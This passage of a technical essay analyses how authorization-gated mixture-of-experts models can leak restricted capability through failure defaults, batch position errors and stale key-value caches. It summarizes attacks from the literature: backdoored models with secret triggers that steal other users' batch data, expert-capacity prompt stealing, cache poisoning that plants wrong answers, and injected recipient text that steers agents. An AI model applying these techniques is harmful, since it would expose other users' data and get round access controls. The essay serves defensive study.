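The server also accepted this header from outside, so an attacker could add it to an ordinary request to make the server skip the login check and prepare the page. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-29927* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classifies the flaw as improper authorization and rates its severity 9.1 out of 10. DIVD (2025), a Dutch institute that tracks security flaws, lists affected releases in every major version from 11 to 15.

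The researchers reported the flaw on 27 February. Vercel gave their first report low priority because it concerned an old version, and confirmed the problem on 14 March. The company released patches for the two newest versions on 17 and 18 March. The patched server checks the header and removes it if the check fails. Operators who could not update had to strip the header before it reached the application. Sites hosted by Vercel, Netlify and Cloudflare Workers were safe because those services handle routing in a separate system, though Vercel describes its own protection as incidental.

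Strictly checking the header's form would not necessarily have helped, since an attacker could copy the correct form. The affected sites had a deeper weakness, which was that their pages required no evidence that the login check had succeeded. If each page had required a permission value that only the middleware could supply, it would have refused any visitor who skipped the middleware, because the value would have been missing. Vercel also recommends against using middleware as the only protection for a page.

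The other case is a deliberate choice. Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, passes prompts and answers through a filter for harmful content. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. The response has status code 200, the ordinary code for success, and includes an error message under `content_filter_results` indicating that the contents are not filtered.

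The customer's software therefore has to check for that message, as Microsoft advises. A program that checks only the status code will treat an unfiltered answer like any other. In the sample responses, an answer that passed the filter contains no filter results, so software that relied on that format could not require proof of a pass. It could only look for proof of a failure, the approach Saltzer and Schroeder warn against.

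Failing open may be reasonable for a parcel-tracking service, where an outage would affect everybody and an unfiltered answer would seldom do harm. It would be much riskier if the filter separated two classes of users, as Anthropic's classifiers do for Claude Fable 5.1. If such a filter followed Microsoft's rule, every general user would get a vetted user's access whenever the filter went down, and an attacker might try to overload it on purpose.

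### When refusal does harm

Denying by default reduces availability. Saltzer and Schroeder count "unauthorized denial of use" as a security violation, alongside the unauthorized release or modification of information, and give crashing a system and firing a bullet into a computer as examples. If a gate fails closed, an attacker who cannot get access can still try to block everyone else's by damaging metadata or overloading the policy service.

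Denial could come at an especially bad time for defenders. If a criminal gang breaks into the hospital's network, her employer's login system may be down just when the engineer most urgently needs help with exploits. The gate would then deny her, as it should deny a stranger, because it has no evidence of who she is.

Refusal can also endanger people directly. Zabolotnii warns that failing closed can cause harm through delayed care, denied service, downtime and unequal access to scarce reviewers. In physical systems, the closed state is not always the safe one. An electric lock on a fire exit should open when the power fails, but the lock on a medicine cabinet should stay shut. Stopping a machine halfway through a movement may be more dangerous than letting it finish.

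These costs can be set against the risk of allowing too much. Let p be the chance that a request with unreadable metadata comes from someone without permission. Let H be the average harm from allowing such a request, and C the average cost of denying an authorized user. Denial has the lower expected cost when

pH > (1 − p)C.

If H is 1,000 times C, denial is the better choice once p exceeds about 0.1%. The comparison changes when a refusal might lead to a death and the restricted information is only mildly sensitive. But p also depends on the rule. If a system is known to fail open, attackers will look for ways to send requests with broken metadata, and a larger share of those requests will come from unauthorized people.

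No study described here has measured C in a working service. Zabolotnii's gates wrongly refused two of 87 harmless changes, but he points out that this result depends on the cases he wrote and does not show whether failing closed does little harm. The harm from delays, queues for human review and lost service remains unmeasured.

Some designs try to reduce the harm from denying by default by giving the system something safer to do than stop. In Zabolotnii's example, an agent preparing a medication order finds that the patient's medication list is out of date. The gate blocks the order and the agent fetches a new list. A qualified clinician must then review the order. If none is available in time, the system postpones the order or stops, but never approves it automatically. This prevents a dangerous prescription, but the patient may still have to wait, so Zabolotnii also calls for limits on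 service delays and a named person responsible for the fallback.

Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, pairs a mandatory gate on actions with a controller that moves the system into a restricted or alternative safe state. An accountable person must authorize the return to normal operation. The proposal is conceptual, with no working system or measurements, and a safe state would have to be defined separately for a ventilator, a factory robot and a hospital records system.

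### Serving the public model instead

An authorization-gated model has a safe state because a denied request can still go to the public experts. Huang and Singh advise operators to fail closed, or deny access, when identity or policy services are unavailable. In their design this switches off only the added skill and the rest of the system keeps working, which is called a degraded mode. If the engineer's metadata goes missing, she still gets an answer from the same model that every other customer uses.

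A degraded mode is only as useful as the public model is at the task. Denying access to the private experts lowered Qwen's score by about 17 points on the ToolFailBench cases that require a tool, but on the 25 cases that need none, it answered 24 correctly either way. A public model that declines to write exploits may be little better than an outage for an engineer who needs a working one.

Not every gate can offer this. Khan's scrambling method returns a fixed block marker to a denied user. For agents, an operator can separate reading and drafting from acting. Weng and colleagues describe a clinical assistant that may analyze symptoms and draft recommendations but can never write to a patient's record on its own authority. If its authorization fails, a doctor can still read the draft and place the order herself.

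A degraded mode also weakens part of the case for failing closed. Saltzer and Schroeder expected people to notice a wrongful refusal quickly, but a denied user of Huang and Singh's model gets an ordinary answer that may just be worse. On the sealed CCTU test, the private experts made no measurable difference, so users doing that kind of work would have been unlikely to notice the denial. A renamed field could shut out every authorized customer for weeks, and the operator might see only a few complaints about quality.

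Without changing the decision to deny access, operators can tell users when an answer came from the public model. They can also record whether τ was 0 because the user lacked permission, a field was missing or had the wrong type, or the policy service did not respond. An increase in missing fields just after a software update would point to a fault in the update. Users don't need to see these details, and an attacker who learned them would still get only the public experts. Huang and Singh also ask operators to provide a way to appeal and correct denials, which users can use only if they know they were denied.

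An operator may still want an override for emergencies, such as letting a duty manager restore the hospital engineer's access by hand during an attack. This would reduce the harm from an outage but create another way to obtain τ = 1 when the usual identity checks are not working. An attacker could cause the outage and then telephone the duty manager. The override therefore needs a proof of identity that does not depend on the failed service, a short time limit, and a record of who approved it.

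## Batches that mix authorized and unauthorized requests

After the resolver sets τ, the model server must apply it to the right request. The server processes requests in batches, and the requests in a batch change from one forward pass to the next. If the server attaches one request's permission to another, a denied user can reach the private experts even though the resolver set τ correctly.

### How requests share a forward pass

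With a fixed batch, the server starts a group of requests together and waits for the longest answer before it starts the next group. A request that needs 20 tokens then leaves its position idle while another request in the batch generates 500. Busy servers avoid this waste with continuous batching, which removes finished requests and admits waiting ones between forward passes. A new request may take a finished one's position, and a running request may move to another position before its answer is complete.

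Requests also contribute different numbers of tokens. The server can process all the tokens of a new prompt in one pass, but once the model is generating the answer, the request usually adds only one token per pass. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) describes how the tokens of all the requests form a single list at a mixture-of-experts layer. One request may therefore occupy many rows of the router's input array, while another occupies only one.

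The server has to track which permission belongs to each request and which request each token belongs to. An attacker cannot choose a position in the batch but can send many requests at once and vary their lengths, which affects how the server groups them and when positions become free. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) includes this ability in its threat model.

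### A denied request in an authorized position

Suppose a batch has eight positions, which alternate between authorized and denied requests. Authorized request C finishes after step 40, and denied request I takes its position at step 41. The table shows what happens if the server stores permissions by position and does not update them.

| Position | Request at step 40 | Request at step 41 | Correct τ at step 41 | τ left over from step 40 |
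|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | B | B | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | C | I | 0 | **1** |
| 4 | D | D | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | E | E | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | F | F | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | G | G | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | H | H | 0 | 0 |

The layer applies C's mask to I, so private experts process I's tokens. The attacker doesn't need special wording or false metadata. The opposite error would put an authorized request in a denied position, so it would lose its access.

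Setting a position's permission to 0 whenever a new request arrives would prevent this mistake. But suppose no request is waiting when C finishes, and the server moves H from position 8 to position 3 to close the gap. The reset doesn't run because no new request has arrived, so H gets C's permission partway through its answer.

The server can avoid both errors by storing each permission under a unique request identifier and rebuilding the list before every forward pass. For the request at position i, it looks up

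τᵢ = permission[id(i)],

and uses 0 if it finds no entry. H then keeps its own permission wherever it moves.

### Three permissions for seven tokens

Even with a correct list of permissions, the server can make a mistake when it expands the list from one entry per request to one per token. Suppose one pass includes a denied request, P, with a five-token prompt, as well as an authorized request, Q, and a denied request, R, which contribute one token each. The server has three permissions, 0, 1 and 0, but the masked layer needs seven, one for each token. The table compares the correct expansion with two plausible mistakes.

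| Token row | Request | Correct τ | Repeating 0, 1, 0 down the array | Giving each request three rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | P | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| 3 | P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | P | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 5 | P | 0 | **1** | **1** |
| 6 | Q | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| 7 | R | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either mistake sends two of P's tokens to private experts. The version with three rows per request is harder to notice because Q and R get the right permission and the only error is that P gains access. Checking that the list has seven entries would not catch either mistake.

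Both methods also give the right answer when every request contributes one token, because three permissions then match three rows. A developer who tested the gate only while the model was generating answers would miss the fault, which would appear when a new prompt joined the batch.

The correct method counts the tokens each request contributes. For lengths of 5, 1 and 1, the running totals are 5, 6 and 7, so rows 1 to 5 belong to P, row 6 to Q and row 7 to R. The server has to recalculate these totals at every step because it may split a long prompt over several passes.

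Huang and Singh tested mixed batches with eight rows that alternated between allow and deny. Their software counts selections separately for each row and layer, so a total for the whole batch cannot hide a mistake in one row. No denied row used a private expert.

The alternating pattern would miss some mistakes, however. If a fault shifted every permission by two positions, each row would still receive the right value, so an irregular pattern would be a better test. Huang and Singh's procedure also clears the stored state before each new sample, so their results don't show whether the gate would work when requests reuse one another's positions on a busy server.

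### When safety records stay with the position

Zhang and colleagues tested position reuse directly. Their system runs inside vLLM and enforces content rules, such as a ban on instructions for breaking into computers. While the model writes, detectors read its activations and collect evidence of harmful content. The system creates an empty record under the request's identifier when the request enters the batch, stores the evidence there, and deletes the record when the request finishes.

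Each run consisted of 852 prompts submitted twice, for a total of 1,704 requests. The server processed up to 32 or 128 requests at once, with answers limited to 512 tokens so that requests kept entering and leaving the batch. Across 22 runs and 37,488 requests, no evidence, stored state or decision reached the wrong request.

They then stored the records by batch position and removed the reset at admission, leaving the detectors and rules unchanged. Under a policy that checked the evidence after every token, 904 of 1,704 decisions changed. In 878 of those cases, the server released a response to a harmful request that it had previously refused. Ordinary batching caused these failures without any attempt to exploit it.

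A second policy, which checked the evidence once after 64 tokens, failed more safely. It also verified that the server had made every required observation and completed the check. The misplaced records left gaps, so the policy refused the affected requests. An authorization gate could similarly send the request identifier along with τ and deny access if the identifier does not match the tokens in that row.

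These experiments test batching but do not test permissions. Their content rules apply to every user, and the evidence for each decision builds up as the model writes, whereas τ is fixed before the model starts. The 904 changed decisions therefore do not predict how many denied users would gain access. If batch positions kept stale permissions, that number would depend on how many positions had last held an authorized request.

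Keeping separate records for each request seems to reduce throughput only slightly. Zhang and colleagues' system, including its detectors, retained at least 96.4% of vLLM's normal throughput. But it does not support speculative decoding, which drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them together, or models split across several processors. Operators who use either feature would have to test their own record-keeping.

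### Differences caused by arithmetic

Two identical requests can get different answers even when every permission and record is in the right place. Computers round numbers during a calculation, so the order of addition can affect the result. Suppose a processor keeps only three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

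Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order when the batch changes. The effect is usually tiny, but it can change which token the model chooses when two have almost equal scores. The rest of the answer may then differ, because each later token depends on the earlier ones.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the two copies of a prompt received different decisions in 0.8% to 6.3% of pairs under vLLM's default settings, although each decision still used the right request's evidence. vLLM's batch-invariant mode prevents other requests from affecting the arithmetic. In that mode, both copies received the same decision in all 5,964 pairs. The researchers also ran the experiment with misplaced records in this mode, so rounding cannot explain its 904 changed decisions. They say that batch-invariant mode reduces throughput but do not report by how much.

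Rounding also makes it hard to verify a gate by comparing outputs. In Huang and Singh's tests, answers to denied requests differed from the original model's in 15 of 100 ToolMind cases and 99 of 100 ToolFailBench cases, even though no private expert ran. Denied and public outputs matched exactly on the sealed CCTU test and on DeepSeek.

The DeepSeek audit originally required identical scores for every possible next token, even in batches of different shapes, but that check failed. Huang and Singh then compared full scores only between batches of the same shape. For mixed batches, they required the same expert choices in each row and the same most likely next token. They made this change before generating the held-out answers and disclosed it. The looser standard is reasonable for text, but rounding cannot explain a private expert running when its score is set to −∞, because a small numerical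 error cannot raise that score.

A refusal that depends on a learned score has no such protection. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) compared 14,250 records under five mixes of other requests. It found no overall effect on refusals, but it could reliably detect only effects of 4.7 percentage points or more. Of the 31 answers that flipped, 28 became less safe. The study confirmed in only 22.1% of cases that requests had shared a batch, so it may have missed smaller effects. An attacker whose prompt is narrowly refused could send it again and hope for a different batch.

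### Competition for places in an expert

Other requests in a batch can also affect an answer in some mixture-of-experts models, because these models limit how many tokens each expert may process in a pass. If the router assigns too many tokens to one expert, the layer drops the extra ones or sends them to another expert. A dropped token skips the expert and continues to the next layer.

Suppose an expert has room for two tokens, and two requests each send it two. If the server assigns places in order, the earlier request fills the expert and the later one gets no place. Hayes and colleagues used this effect to change another user's answer without altering the model's weights. They gave Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available model with eight experts per layer, a batch of eight 12-token prompts. The attacker wrote seven, and the victim wrote the eighth, which asked for the sum of 1 and 1. After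 the attacker's tokens filled one expert, the model's most likely answer changed from 2 to 1.

The demonstration relied on conditions that favored the attacker, who controlled the rest of the batch, always put the victim last, and could see the model's output scores for the victim. Mixtral normally has no capacity limit, so the researchers added one of 38 tokens per expert. The attack failed when each expert had room for at least half of the batch's 96 tokens. Removing the limit prevents the attack but reduces efficiency, and randomizing the order of the batch makes the attack harder.

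Huang and Singh's private experts serve only authorized requests, so a denied user could not fill them, but authorized and denied requests still share experts in the other layers. If the public experts in a masked layer were full and the server sent a denied user's overflow token to any expert with room, the token could reach a private expert. The server has to drop the token or find room for it among the public experts.

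The competition for places can reveal text as well as change it. In expert-choice routing, each expert selects the tokens it scores highest across the whole batch, so one user's tokens can displace another's. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, used this to guess a victim's prompt one token at a time. The attacker fills all but one of an expert's places, then submits a guess. If the guess matches the victim's token, the two have equal scores, and their order in the batch decides which gets the last place. The attacker swaps the order and checks whether the output changes.

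The method recovered 996 of 1,000 short messages, using about 100 queries to the target for each token. The messages were common English words, and the test used only the first two layers of Mixtral, modified to use expert-choice routing. It also rounded some values to make ties more likely. The attacker needed a copy of the model and control over the batch order, but nobody had tampered with the model to help the attacker. Yona and colleagues consider the attack currently infeasible against real services. They recommend keeping different users' data independent within a batch.

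Expert-choice routing would also complicate the policy mask. Suppose a private expert must select 24 tokens, but the batch contains only 10 authorized ones. Even if every denied token has a score of −∞, a rule that always takes the top 24 will select 14 denied tokens. To exclude them, the expert would have to leave those 14 places empty. Huang and Singh's design avoids this problem because each token chooses its experts, and denied tokens can choose only public ones.

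New optimizations can introduce similar dependencies. *XShare* (2026) speeds up generation by making requests in a batch share a limited set of experts, so the experts used for one request can depend partly on the other requests. An authorization-gated model would need a separate set of experts for each permission.

Some attacks slow responses without giving a denied user access to private experts. In *RepetitionCurse* (2025), for example, an attacker's prompts overload particular experts in an unmodified model, and ordinary users in the same batch wait as long as the attacker for their first token. In a common setup with eight GPUs, the service normally met a response-time target for 99% of requests, but under attack it met the target for between 86.4% and 98.6%.

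### Models altered to cross the boundary

A compromised model can break the separation between requests much more directly. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes a change to the sequence of operations a model performs. When a prompt begins with a secret trigger, the altered model copies data between positions in the batch. The attacker can then receive another user's answer or replace it with their own.

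Another version made the model repeat the victim's prompt in its answer, which the attacker could then steal. At the best layer for each of the three models tested, this worked in 88% to 100% of trials. The attacker must alter the model before the operator deploys it and then share a batch with the victim. Huang and Singh's threat model excludes this kind of tampering, but an operator who downloads a model from an unreliable source could install a tampered one.

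Two other attacks also need a compromised model. *Capacity Overflow* (2026) hides harmful behavior in an image model behind an expert that suppresses it. In a large batch, some tokens exceed that expert's capacity and skip the suppression, so an audit with small batches may miss the behavior. In *Trigger the Straggler* (2026), an altered router sends tokens with a secret trigger to a few experts. The attack increased the slowest waiting times for a first token by 43% and reduced throughput by 14%, relative to ordinary traffic.

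Küchler and colleagues also built a tool that checks a model for data paths between users before the model is deployed. It gives each user's input a number, then tracks the lowest and highest numbers that could have influenced each value in the model. If user 3's output has the range 3 to 3, no other user affected it. If the range is 2 to 3, user 2's input may have affected it.

The researchers applied the checker to 1,680 public model files and proved that 361 kept users separate for the input sizes tested. Another 269 leaked information unintentionally because they calculated a rounding step from the whole batch, as in the attack by Foerster and colleagues. The checker produced neither result for the remaining files. Even a successful proof holds only if the server builds and separates its batches correctly, so the checker would not detect a permission left behind in position 3.

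### Keeping permissions in separate batches

An operator could avoid mixed permissions by putting authorized and denied requests in separate batches. Every token in a batch would then have the same τ, so mixing up positions could not give a denied request access. This would also close the leaks described above between the two groups, but not those between users in the same group. The scheduler would still have to put each request in the right batch.

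Separating authorized from unauthorized requests can substantially reduce throughput on a single machine, because the processor has to read the model's weights for every forward pass, whatever the batch size. If a pass takes 20 milliseconds plus 0.2 milliseconds per request, one mixed batch of 32 requests takes 26.4 milliseconds, while two separate batches of 16 take 46.4, which lowers throughput by 43%. With 256 requests split evenly, the loss is 22%. These figures are illustrative, and none of the studies above measured the overhead of separating batches by permission.

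A server can also split a mixed batch only at the layers where the requests need different modules. *On-the-Fly Adaptive Distillation of Transformer to Dual-State Linear Attention* (2025) describes how requests that need different modules at one layer can still be batched together at the others. Huang and Singh's private experts occupy only two layers, so separating whole batches would duplicate passes through many layers where authorized and denied requests use the same modules.

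A large provider may lose little by using separate machines for authorized and denied users if each group has enough traffic to fill its own batches. The machines for denied users could also leave out the private experts entirely, so no bookkeeping mistake there could cause them to run. The authorized machines would still have to check τ, in case a denied request reached them by mistake.

If the restricted skill is hazardous, such as writing exploits, an operator could reasonably run separate batches for a small group of vetted users and accept the cost of idle machines. For a less sensitive skill, mixed batches may be acceptable if the server stores permissions for each request, rebuilds the token mask at every step and denies access when the permissions and the mask do not match.

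## Stale key-value caches and stale decisions

Keeping each permission on the right row protects a request only while the model is processing it. The keys and values from that computation can stay in memory for minutes or hours afterwards. If a later request uses them under a different permission, the private experts can affect its answer without running again. The authorization decision can also go out of date, because an operator may withdraw a permission after the resolver has read it.

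### What a cache stores and how servers reuse it

Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers, and each stores a key and a value for every token, so the cache for a 2,000-token conversation holds 96,000 keys and 96,000 values. These don't record who sent the text or what permission applied, so the server has to store that information separately.

An application can keep a session handle, a reference to the cache of one conversation. When the user sends another message, the application gives the model only the new tokens, and the model attends to everything in that cache. With a prefix cache, the application instead sends the whole conversation each time. The server looks for stored keys and values that it computed from the same opening tokens, reuses them up to the first difference, and computes the rest.

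Suppose the hospital engineer pastes a document into a conversation and then deletes it. Her next request no longer contains the document, so with a prefix cache, the match ends where the document used to begin. With a session handle, the model keeps using the document's keys and values unless the application removes them.

### How private output can reach a denied request

Huang and Singh put Qwen's private experts at layers 46 and 47, the last two layers counting from 0. The following derivation comes from the model's architecture and is not one of their findings.

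Let aₜ be the vector for token t after the attention step of layer 46. The layer's experts then add their output, Pₜ if the private experts run or Uₜ if the public ones do. The vector that enters layer 47 is therefore

xₜ = aₜ + Pₜ if τ = 1,
xₜ = aₜ + Uₜ if τ = 0.

Layer 47 rescales this vector and multiplies it by two fixed tables of weights to get the key and value that the server stores:

kₜ = W_K · norm(xₜ), vₜ = W_V · norm(xₜ).

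For an authorized request, the keys and values of layer 47 depend on Pₜ, the output of the private experts. The keys and values of layer 46 do not depend on it, because the server computes them before that layer's experts run. The cache also does not contain the private output of layer 47, because no later layer turns it into keys and values.

Now suppose a denied request picks up this cache. When layer 47 processes a new token s, its attention step adds up the stored values, each multiplied by the share of attention α that the new token gives it:

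oₛ = Σ αₛₜ vₜ.

The policy mask then restricts layer 47 to public experts. No private expert runs, and the route log correctly records none. But oₛ contains values that the private experts helped produce, so those experts have influenced the denied user's answer.

Suppose each value is a single number, and the new token gives shares of 0.6 and 0.4 to two earlier tokens. If the public experts had processed those tokens, the values might be 1.0 and 2.0, and the result would be 1.4. If the private experts had processed them, the values might be 1.5 and 5.0, and the result would be 2.9. In a real model, the keys would also change, which would change the shares.

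Nobody has measured how much of a restricted skill could leak this way. In Qwen the influence passes through only one attention step, so it may be small. An operator who put private experts at layer 10 would expose more, because the keys and values of all 37 later layers would depend on the experts' output.

A session handle creates a larger risk than a prefix cache. An authorized conversation includes the model's own answers, and the cache holds keys and values for every token of those answers at every layer. A denied user whose request inherits the handle could ask the model to repeat an earlier answer without supplying any of its text. With a prefix cache, the user would have to supply the exact text of the answer before the server reused its keys and values, and would then gain only the change at layer 47.

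Both leaks can still occur when the module does not participate, and Huang and Singh explicitly exclude information that travels through the attention layers shared by all users. Their system relies on a separate rule to prevent denied requests from using an authorized user's cache.

### Putting the permission into the cache's label

Under that rule, every cache carries a policy tag that records the authorization decision, the revision of the base model, and a fingerprint of the private experts' checkpoint (the saved file of their weights). Before the model runs, the server compares the tag with the current request and rejects the cache if any part differs.

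The cache tag has to include the authorization decision because of layer 47. A new revision of the base model can change the keys and values at every layer, so the old ones no longer match the model. The fingerprint covers the case where the operator retrains the private experts without changing the base model. Without it, an authorized request could mix output from the old and new experts.

Huang and Singh tested the rule in eight scenarios by presenting an authorized cache to a denied request. The server rejected it every time, and a denied run from an empty cache then gave exactly the expected result. Because the rejection came before the model ran, the test does not show what a denied user would have gained from the cache.

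The server can store the tag beside a session handle and compare it at each request. A prefix cache has no single handle, so the tag must be part of the key the server uses to look up stored blocks.

According to vLLM's documentation on *prefix caching*, the serving program builds each lookup key with a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint. The input is the tokens in a block, the hash of the previous block, and any extra values needed to make the block unique. These extras include the identity of a LoRA adapter, because the same text produces different keys and values when an adapter is on. Switching to private experts also changes the keys and values, so the permission belongs in the lookup key too.

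One way to add it is through a salt, an extra value mixed into a hash. As another version of vLLM's *prefix caching* page explains, a request can carry an optional `cache_salt`, which goes into the hash of the first block. Each later hash includes the one before it, so the salt affects them all. With H for the hash function and B₁, B₂ and B₃ for the tokens in three blocks, the lookup keys are

h₁ = H(salt, B₁), h₂ = H(h₁, B₂), h₃ = H(h₂, B₃).

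Suppose the engineer and an outsider send prompts with the same first 48 tokens, which fill three blocks. Without a salt, all three lookup keys match, and the outsider's request reuses keys and values from the engineer's authorized run. If the gateway gives authorized and denied requests different salts, h₁, h₂ and h₃ all differ. The server then finds no match and computes the outsider's blocks from the beginning.

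Since the salt travels with the request, the gateway must set it and discard any value that the user supplied. Otherwise, a denied user who learned an authorized user's salt could copy it. A safer salt would be

salt = MAC_k(account, τ, model revision, checkpoint fingerprint),

where MAC_k is a keyed fingerprint that only the holder of the secret key k can compute. Including the account also separates users who have the same permission, which closes the timing leak between them but gives the server fewer matches to reuse.

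The method depends on different inputs having different hashes. An older page, vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, warned that the default hash could in theory give two different prefixes the same lookup key. It advised operators with several customers to switch to SHA-256, a cryptographic hash, which adds about 6 milliseconds for 50,000 tokens. SHA-256 has been the default since version 0.11, according to vLLM. Operators on older versions should check the setting, because a collision could return another user's block even when the salts differ.

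### Reusing text at a new position

Prefix caches work poorly when many users include the same document at different places in their prompts. Some newer systems therefore store keys and values for a chunk of text and reuse them wherever that chunk appears. *HijackKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this reuse lets one user influence another's answer.

Reusing cached keys and values is safe when the prefix matches exactly, because each token's keys and values depend only on that token and those before it. The same opening text therefore always gives the same result, so an attacker cannot plant anything in the cache that the victim's own request would not have produced.

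This argument assumes that every request goes through the same computation. In an authorization-gated model, the keys and values at layer 47 depend on τ as well as on the text, so identical text can produce different caches. A prefix cache that is safe for an ordinary model therefore needs a policy tag in a gated one.

The argument also fails for ordinary models when a cached chunk is reused at a new position. The chunk's keys and values depend on the text that preceded it when the server cached it. Zhang and colleagues found that changing the preceding text typically altered the keys by about 50% and the values by about 25%.

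An attacker can exploit this by sending a request that puts specially prepared text before a document other people use. The server stores the keys and values for the document's chunks and reuses them when another user's prompt includes the same document. The victim's request contains none of the attacker's text, so a filter that scans it would detect nothing wrong.

In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, the stored chunks made up 30% of the victim's context, and the victim asked a factual question. When the server reused the chunks unchanged, the model gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer in every successful comparison. Existing systems recompute some of the reused tokens to improve accuracy. With 10% recomputed, the attack succeeded 85% to 94% of the time, depending on how the system chose the tokens. With 50% recomputed, it succeeded 31% to 49% of the time.

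Recomputing more tokens helps but removes much of the benefit of caching. When 80% of tokens were recomputed, the success rate fell to between 11.5% and 13%, but the recomputation overhead was 3.5 to 4 times the lowest in the comparison.

The attacker in these tests had a copy of the target model. When the researchers prepared the text on Llama-3.1-8B and used it against the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, it changed about 75% of the answers but produced the attacker's chosen answer only 37% of the time. The attacker also has to get the altered chunk into the cache before someone else's harmless request caches an ordinary version.

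If an authorization-gated service reused chunks this way, a denied user could influence answers to authorized users, and those answers might lead to tool calls. Policy tags would prevent this, but they would not protect users with the same permission from one another. For that, the operator would also need to keep a separate cache for each user or process shared documents with no user's text before them. Zhang and colleagues consider their attack less applicable to systems that encode each chunk independently.

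### Deleted text that stays in a session

A session handle can keep text in use after the application has deleted it. In *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), an agent has to send a confidential summary to a recipient called finance-desk. While exploring a possible next step, it comes across text that names a recipient controlled by an attacker. The application rejects that step, deletes the text from its transcript, and asks the model to choose the recipient.

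To show that the cache causes a mistake, an experiment must rule out that the model read the attacker's text in the request. Zhang and Yang therefore gave the model the same final tokens in two runs and changed only the cache. One run kept the keys and values from the rejected step, and the other used a cache rebuilt from the transcript after the deletion. They checked in every case that the attacker's recipient did not appear in the final tokens.

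They tested seven models with the text arriving as a retrieved document, a tool result or a user message. The text either stated the recipient neutrally, suggested using it, or ordered the model to use it, which made nine cases per model and 63 in all. The table shows how many times the model chose the attacker's recipient.

| Model | Cache kept after deletion | Cache rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 9 of 9 | 0 |
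| GLM-4-9B | 9 of 9 | 0 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 6 of 9 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1 of 9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0 of 9 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 0 of 9 | 0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0 of 9 | 0 |
| **Total** | **25 of 63** | **0 of 63** |

The model chose the wrong recipient in 10 of 21 cases when the attacker's text contained a command, and in 7 of 21 even when the wording was neutral. In all 63 cases, keeping the deleted text in the cache gave the same result as putting it back into the prompt, so deleting it from the transcript alone had no effect on the decision.

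The two caches differed in length, which alone might have changed the answer. To rule this out, Zhang and Yang replaced the attacker's name in the rejected text with the same number of neutral tokens, and all 25 wrong choices disappeared.

They also ran the test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model that Huang and Singh extended. It chose the attacker's recipient in all 9 cases with the old cache and in none after they rebuilt it. This version had no private experts, so the result is not evidence about the leak through layer 47. It does add evidence that inheriting a session is risky, because the model acted on text that existed only in its cache.

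The researchers chose the models and wrote the prompts, so 25 of 63 is not an estimate of how often real agents would fail. Their test program also let the agent send the summary to anyone. A separate check on the recipient would have stopped the delivery, but no check on tools would stop a denied user from reading a restricted answer in an old session.

Developers can create this fault without doing anything unusual. It appeared when the researchers carried a cache between turns in the standard way in Hugging Face's transformers, a popular model library, and simply removed the rejected message from the list. It also appeared with LangGraph, an agent framework that can return a conversation to an earlier point. LangGraph restored the transcript correctly, but it does not manage the model's cache, and 25 of 45 cases still went wrong.

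Telling the model to ignore rejected content only reduced wrong choices from 25 to 14 of 45 on five of the models, with no improvement on GLM-4-9B. Nothing in the cache marks the old text as rejected, so the model cannot reliably identify which content the instruction refers to.

The fault affects retained session handles. The widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang look up prefixes by the tokens in each request, so they do not restore text that the request no longer contains. Zhang and Yang list commercial providers' hidden caches as unknown.

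### A cache for the current text and the current permission

Zhang and Yang give an exact condition for a correct deletion. Let L be the transcript that remains, let κ(L) be the cache that the model would compute from it with no earlier state, and let K be the cache that the model actually uses. The deletion is complete if

K = κ(L).

Three of the seven models chose the right recipient in every case, but they failed this condition too. Their caches still contained the attacker's text, and a different prompt might have led them to act on it. So a good answer from a denied request does not prove that its cache is clean.

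For an authorization-gated model, the condition has to include the permission and the weights. With M for the current versions of the base model and private experts, it becomes

K = κ(L, τ, M).

A policy tag checks τ and M but not L. After the application deletes a message, the permission and model versions still match, so Huang and Singh's three-part tag would accept a session handle that still contains the message. Their tests avoided this by starting each sample with an empty cache. The table compares the two kinds of check, assuming the cache survives the change.

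| Change since the server made the cache | Matching tokens only | Matching the policy tag only |
|---|---|---|
| The application deleted a message | Stops before the message | **Reuses it** |
| The operator revoked the permission | **Reuses the cache** | Rejects the cache |
| The operator updated the model or private experts | **Reuses the cache** | Rejects the cache |

A server therefore needs both checks. For a session handle, it could store a fingerprint of the tokens used to build the cache and compare it with the application's transcript before adding a new message. Either check works only if the cache manager, which the operator must trust, applies it every time.

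### Rebuilding, truncating or restoring

When a check fails, the server can discard the cache and run the remaining text through the model again. If the deleted text came at the end, the server can instead truncate the cache to its earlier length. It can also restore a copy saved before the deleted text arrived. All three methods worked in all 36 cases on the four models that had made mistakes, and in all nine cases on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

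Their costs differ. Zhang and Yang did not time the methods against one another, but they measured how long one server took to process n tokens:

t(n) = 16.17 + 0.0127n milliseconds.

By this formula, rebuilding a cache for 10,000 tokens would take about 143 milliseconds. The measurements went only up to 960 tokens, and for long conversations the real time would rise faster than the formula does. Truncating the cache needs no new computation, because the server only drops the last entries. Restoring a saved copy also avoids the computation but takes memory. If each token's keys and values occupied 100 kilobytes, a copy for 10,000 tokens would need about a gigabyte.

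| Method | Main cost | After a deleted message | After a revoked permission |
|---|---|---|---|
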